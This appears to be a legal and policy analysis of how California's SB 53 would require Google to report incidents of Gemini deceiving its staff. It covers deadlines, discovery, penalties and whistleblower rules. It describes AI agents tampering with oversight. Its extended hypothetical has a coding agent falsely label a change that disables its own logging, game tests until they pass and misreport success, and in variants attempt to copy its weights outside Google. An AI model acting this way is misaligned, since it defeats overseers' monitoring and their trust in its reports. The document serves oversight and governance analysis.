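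METR's work also suggests how Google could settle whether Argon hid its tampering from staff. The investigators searched the agents' reasoning separately for attempts to deceive automated checks and attempts to deceive people, a distinction missing from Google's public account of Argon. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the report, objected to the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol and to OpenAI's limits on the dates and questions the investigators could cover. If Google commissioned a similar review of Argon, it should let the reviewers set the scope and use a model from outside the Gemini family.

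## From an alert to a report: SB 53's duties and Google's published procedure

Once Google's staff find that Gemini has deceived them in a way that meets the deception clause, SB 53 requires them to report a short list of facts by a deadline, but they must work out when that deadline starts. Google's published framework gives little detail about what happens in the meantime.

### Deadlines and contents

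Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent openly interfered with a hospital's computers, it might endanger patients without yet having hurt anyone or deceived anyone at Google. SB 53 would then set no deadline for reporting this, although other laws might.

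It is unclear whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which could mean that a call to the police is enough, or only that the shorter deadline comes first. The second reading fits the law better, because Cal OES has to review developers' incident reports and needs to receive them to do so. A developer can avoid the question by contacting both the police and Cal OES.

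New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS. A 72-hour limit would bring earlier warnings but also more errors, because investigators may need longer than that to tell deception from a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report to correct errors. It doesn't have to, even if the incident turns out to be worse than it first thought.

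Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list doesn't include the model's name, the relevant logs, the number of copies running or what the developer has done to stop the behavior. A plain description would normally cover some of this, but Google could probably comply with a few paragraphs.

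The reasons are the hardest part of the report to write for a deception incident, because Google would have to explain why its own model's behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Nothing in SB 53 stops the state from later using that explanation against the company. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a developer's lawyers will probably be cautious about what they put in writing.

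### When an alert becomes a discovery

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". When a monitor flags an agent's run, the 15 days could start when the alert is raised, when a person establishes what the model did, or when the company decides that the conduct meets the clause.

Counting the reporting deadline from the alert would be unreasonable, because nearly all alerts are false. If the deadline ran from the company's decision instead, Google could extend it by postponing a meeting, and a company that never reached a decision would never be late.

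The best reading is that a developer discovers an incident when its staff know the facts that make it one, even if nobody has yet classified it as an incident. Two passages in AGORA's copy of the law support this. One requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the other is a finding that timely reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks".

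Google could object that the catastrophic risk condition requires a judgment, so its staff can't know all the relevant facts until they have assessed the risk. This is a fair point if the assessment takes a few days of repeated tests, but it wouldn't justify an assessment with no end date.

An unread alert is a harder case, because if it sits in a queue for three weeks, nobody at Google has discovered anything in the ordinary sense. US health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such rule. A court might interpret the law to include one, but until then a developer effectively gets more time to report if its reviewers are slow.

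The time Google has to report also depends on whose knowledge counts. The first person to read a suspicious run may be a contractor or a junior engineer who has never heard of the deception clause. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so Google would be taking a risk if it counted from the day its lawyers found out. The difference could be large. At OpenAI in June 2026, responders traced an alert to the right test weeks before the company's leaders understood what its agents were doing.

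Unclear duties can leave incidents unreported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the equivalent European duty, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason. In California, a developer could be unsure of both what to report and the deadline for reporting it.

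### What the state does with a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving serious weight to trade secrets and security.

The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. CalMatters, a California news site, adds that even the versions lawmakers receive may have redactions covering what companies call trade secrets.

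From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters notes that the public won't learn which models were involved. The law doesn't require separate figures for each kind of incident, so readers might not be able to tell incidents of deception from incidents in which people were injured after a theft of model weights.

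A total of zero would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that no model deceived its developer, that no developer noticed, or that developers noticed but decided the clause's conditions weren't met. Cal OES could help by publishing the number of reports in each category and explaining how it handled borderline cases, as long as this didn't identify the companies. Keeping them anonymous may be difficult because so few companies train frontier models.

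*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's practical effect depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it. Of the 13 companies his Stanford group studied, only three regularly reported incidents.

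Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks that Newsom made a mistake by choosing a narrower law and that the problem goes back to that choice (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Newsom has since recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, November 18, 2026). These recommendations don't change Google's present duties. Independent testing during training could make the biggest difference to the deception clause, because people outside the company could then notice an incident that its own staff had missed or dismissed.

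### Penalties and protected employee reports

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which Google far exceeds. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of that revenue for any large developer.

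The expected cost of staying silent is smaller still. Suppose Google's lawyers see a 40% chance that a court would consider an event reportable, and a 10% chance that the state would ever hear about it. The expected penalty is then at most

0.4 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $40,000.

The Attorney General might find more than one violation in one episode, such as a missing report and a misleading public statement, but the total penalty would still be small for Google. The California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws probably give Google stronger reasons to comply.

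Employees can raise that 10% considerably. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. An employee who reviews Gemini's alerts and reasonably believes Google unlawfully withheld a report can rely on the second ground, without having to show a danger to the public.

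Google must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. The person who raises a concern gets monthly updates, and officers and directors receive the disclosures and responses at least quarterly, unless the allegation is about them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, Google must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

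Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff whose work doesn't directly address these risks. This matters for detecting deception because the first person to notice a strange log entry may be an ordinary software engineer. Luskin also argues that the threshold for what employees can report is too high, but her list of critical safety incidents leaves out deception of the developer.

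An employee could also report through Cal OES's portal. But SB 53's employee protections don't list Cal OES as a recipient of reports, so an employee who went there directly might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### Channels for findings that are not incidents

Google will learn far more about Gemini's capacity for deception than it has to report as an incident. It must publish some of that information in a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize Google's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps Google took under its framework.

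A developer can put these summaries in a longer document, such as Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google may redact a public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

Google doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. On a three-month schedule, an assessment finished just after one summary could take about 90 days to reach the state, compared with the 15 days allowed for an incident report.

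The periodic risk assessments that Google promises for models above the TCL seem to be exactly what these summaries should cover. If Google objected that the TCL concerns less than severe harm, that argument would be as weak here as it is under the deception clause.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

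This ban could apply to a company that decides not to report an incident and then describes its model too favorably. For example, Google's reviewers might confirm that Gemini had secretly changed a log. If Google later claimed publicly that its monitors had never found Gemini interfering with oversight, it would struggle to show good faith. The ban probably wouldn't require Google to volunteer the information. But if Google published what looked like a complete list of Gemini's misconduct and left out the log change, the list could be misleading.

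### What Google has published about its procedure

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. One is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. Another is managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework covers the second subject in some detail, mainly through the TCL, but has much less on incidents. In its section on assessing risk, Google writes that it strives to learn from "post-market monitoring", including as part of its "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents". Elsewhere it adds that incident information may lead it to update its risk assessments and safeguards.

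Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline, names an authority or identifies who decides whether to report. The term "post-market" also suggests monitoring after a product's release, but many events that could meet the deception clause would happen earlier, during training or while Google's staff used an unreleased model.

Google's framework also has a section on disclosure to governments, which differs from its legal duty in several ways:

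| | SB 53's incident report | Disclosure under Google's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A model at a CCL that poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety |
| Strength | Google must report | Google "aims" to share relevant information |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for urgent danger | Appropriate government authorities |
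| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for urgent danger | None |
| Contents | Date, reasons, description, internal use | May include model details, test results and planned safeguards |

Google's framework therefore contains no commitment to tell a government if Gemini repeatedly deceives Google's staff while above the TCL but below every CCL. SB 53 might still require a report.

Google could have covered incidents in a separate compliance document, but it doesn't appear to have published one, according to the GovAI team member's post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page lists safety reports and versions of the framework, but no document on SB 53. The framework's only reference to the law is a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance framework.

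One sentence that includes "and/or reporting" describes very little of Google's approach, and an outsider can't tell from it how Google would respond to a deceptive agent. Google may well have detailed internal instructions for reporting incidents, and its framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. Google could also argue that SB 53 only asks for a description of its approach and sets no minimum length.

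The vague wording also makes SB 53 harder to enforce. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer does not follow its own framework, but it is difficult to prove that a company failed to "strive" or "aim". If Google promised that a trained person would read every high-severity alert within two days, the state could check whether that happened.

The lack of a named decision-maker could make SB 53's 15-day deadline harder to meet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Google DeepMind and four other developers sometimes lacked clear decision authority and independent audits. A developer can postpone a release review while two teams argue about a model's risk, but it can't extend the SB 53 deadline.

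### A hypothetical case: a coding agent edits its own log

Suppose a Gemini coding agent maintains software for one of Google's engineering teams. It runs on a frontier model that has reached the TCL. On March 2, 2027, an engineer asks the agent to fix a program whose tests keep failing.

The agent changes its logging settings so that commands in one folder leave no record, and labels the change "reduce log noise". It then reruns the tests in that folder until they happen to pass, and reports success.

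**March 3.** An asynchronous monitor scores the run 91 out of 100 and raises an alert.

On **March 5**, a reviewer opens the run. The agent had written in its chain of thought that staff would question the repeated failures, and that using an unlogged folder would avoid this. The reviewer contacts the security team, which restores the log and restricts the agent's permissions.

**March 8.** Security staff recover the missing commands from a separate server record that the agent couldn't edit. All of them are test runs.

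On **March 11**, researchers finish repeating the task. The agent hid its failures in 12 of 40 runs when told that every test must pass, but in only one of 40 when told that an honest failure was acceptable.

**March 12.** Safety, security and legal staff meet to decide whether to report.

The deadline depends on when discovery occurred:

| Possible moment of discovery | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
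| The monitor raises an alert | March 3 | March 18 |
| The reviewer reads the run | March 5 | March 20 |
| Security staff recover the commands | March 8 | March 23 |
| Google decides that the clause applies | March 12 | March 27 |

March 8 is a defensible starting point, because until then nobody knew what the agent had done in the unlogged folder. But by March 5 the reviewer knew about the false label, its purpose and the log it had defeated. Google would therefore be wise to work toward March 20, which leaves eight days after the meeting. A 72-hour limit starting on March 5 would have ended on March 8, before the researchers had repeated the task.

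Four of the clause's five conditions are easy to apply. The agent runs on a frontier model, and it gave Google's staff a false reason for the change. Its log counts as monitoring even on a narrow reading, and it was doing ordinary work. The meeting will therefore be mostly about the fifth condition, whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The change itself did little to increase that risk, because it hid one folder for three days and the agent used the folder only to run tests. It is more worrying as evidence about the model's aims. In the earlier figures for a very stealthy model, the chance that it aimed to escape oversight was 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe was 1 in 5,000. If a model with that aim is five times as likely to hide its failures like this than one without it, the chance that this model has the aim rises to about 1 in 200, and the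 risk of catastrophe to about 1 in 1,000.

The repeated runs support a fairly low multiplier. The agent rarely hid its failures once it no longer needed a perfect result, which suggests it was mainly trying to complete the task. But Google may be running the same model on much more sensitive systems, and restricting this one agent doesn't remove the risk from the others.

Google could reasonably decide that it has no duty to report, but the case is close. Its staff should draft a report before the meeting anyway, because they may find the weak points in their reasoning as they write. The draft might contain:

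- **Date:** March 2, 2027.
- **Reasons:** A frontier model gave staff a false reason for disabling part of its own log, outside any evaluation. Google has not concluded that this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, but it uses the same model on more sensitive systems.
- **Description:** A coding agent hid failed test runs from staff. Google restored the log on March 5, recovered the commands and found no other hidden activity.
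- **Internal use:** Yes.

The second sentence under "Reasons" explains why the case is doubtful and lets Google file without conceding that it had to. SB 53 does not forbid a precautionary report like this. Filing is the better choice, since a confidential page is a small burden for Google and the state would learn about a kind of deception that could be much more serious in another system. If Google doesn't file, it should at least include the episode in its next summary of internal-use risk.

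### Changing one fact at a time

Some changes to the story would make the answer a clear no. If the agent had labeled its edit "stop logging failed tests", it would have weakened Google's monitoring without deceiving anyone. If testers had set up the task to see whether the agent would secretly disable its log, the evaluation exemption would apply. If the agent had run on a small Gemini model below the computing threshold, SB 53 would encourage a report but not require one.

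Now suppose the security team can't recover the missing commands, so nobody knows what the agent did during three days unobserved. This increases the risk if the agent had a chance to do something dangerous in that time. But Google could argue that missing evidence doesn't "demonstrate" anything. If that argument succeeded, an agent that concealed its actions more thoroughly would be less likely to trigger a report. Google should file a report anyway and amend it if it learns more.

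The answer probably becomes yes if the settings file controls logging for every coding agent at Google. The agent may have had the same modest motive, but its false label would have disabled part of the monitoring of thousands of other agents, some of which might have access to production systems or security software. The deception itself would have created a period when serious misconduct could go unnoticed.

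The case is much clearer if the agent tried to steal the model's weights. Suppose the log change again affects only one folder, but the recovered commands show that the agent used the change to try to copy Gemini's weights to a server outside Google, and a network control blocked the transfer. Wanting the tests to pass doesn't explain this attempt. If a model that aims to escape oversight is 500 times as likely to make the attempt as one that doesn't, the chance that Gemini has that aim rises from 0.1% to about 33%, and the estimated risk of catastrophe from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 15.

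Google would have to report this version even though the transfer failed. A copy on an outside server could operate beyond Google's control, which is one of the ways a catastrophe could happen under the statute. Google would have until March 23 to report if it discovered the incident when staff recovered the commands, or until March 20 if a court counted from the reviewer's first reading.

SB 53 would probably not require an incident report if the agent tried to copy the weights but left its log intact and stated in its summary exactly what it did. The deception clause wouldn't apply because the agent hadn't deceived Google. The part of the definition that covers copying model weights wouldn't apply either, because it requires death or bodily injury.

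The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to any of these versions, because nobody's life is in immediate danger. It would apply if, for example, the agent had used the unlogged folder to interfere with hospital equipment and put patients at risk, provided the event also met the deception clause.

### Where each finding goes

The table covers cases in which Google both uses a frontier model internally and releases it to the public, and no one is killed or injured. "Public report" means the safety report that Google publishes when it deploys the model, and "internal-use summary" means the confidential summary that Google regularly sends to Cal OES. The ban on misleading statements applies in every case.

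| Finding | Incident report to Cal OES? | Other channel | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini passes a stealth test | No | Public report, as part of the summarized risk assessment | Google designed the test to elicit the behavior |
| Gemini reaches the TCL | No | Public report, and internal-use summary if Google assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Reaching a capability threshold isn't an event in which Gemini deceived Google |
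| Gemini takes a shortcut in training and leaves it out of its reasoning | Almost certainly not | Public report, if it affects the risk assessment | An omission may not be a deceptive technique, and a shortcut alone rarely demonstrates catastrophic risk |
| Gemini tampers with its grader | Probably not | Public report, if it affects the risk assessment | The answer could change if Gemini also hid the tampering from staff |
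| Gemini conceals a change to its own log | Uncertain | Internal-use summary, if it affects the risk assessment | What the change hid, and how much monitoring it disabled |
| Gemini conceals a log change and tries to copy its weights | Yes, within 15 days of discovery | Internal-use summary, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The attempt is strong evidence that Gemini aims to escape control, even if it fails |
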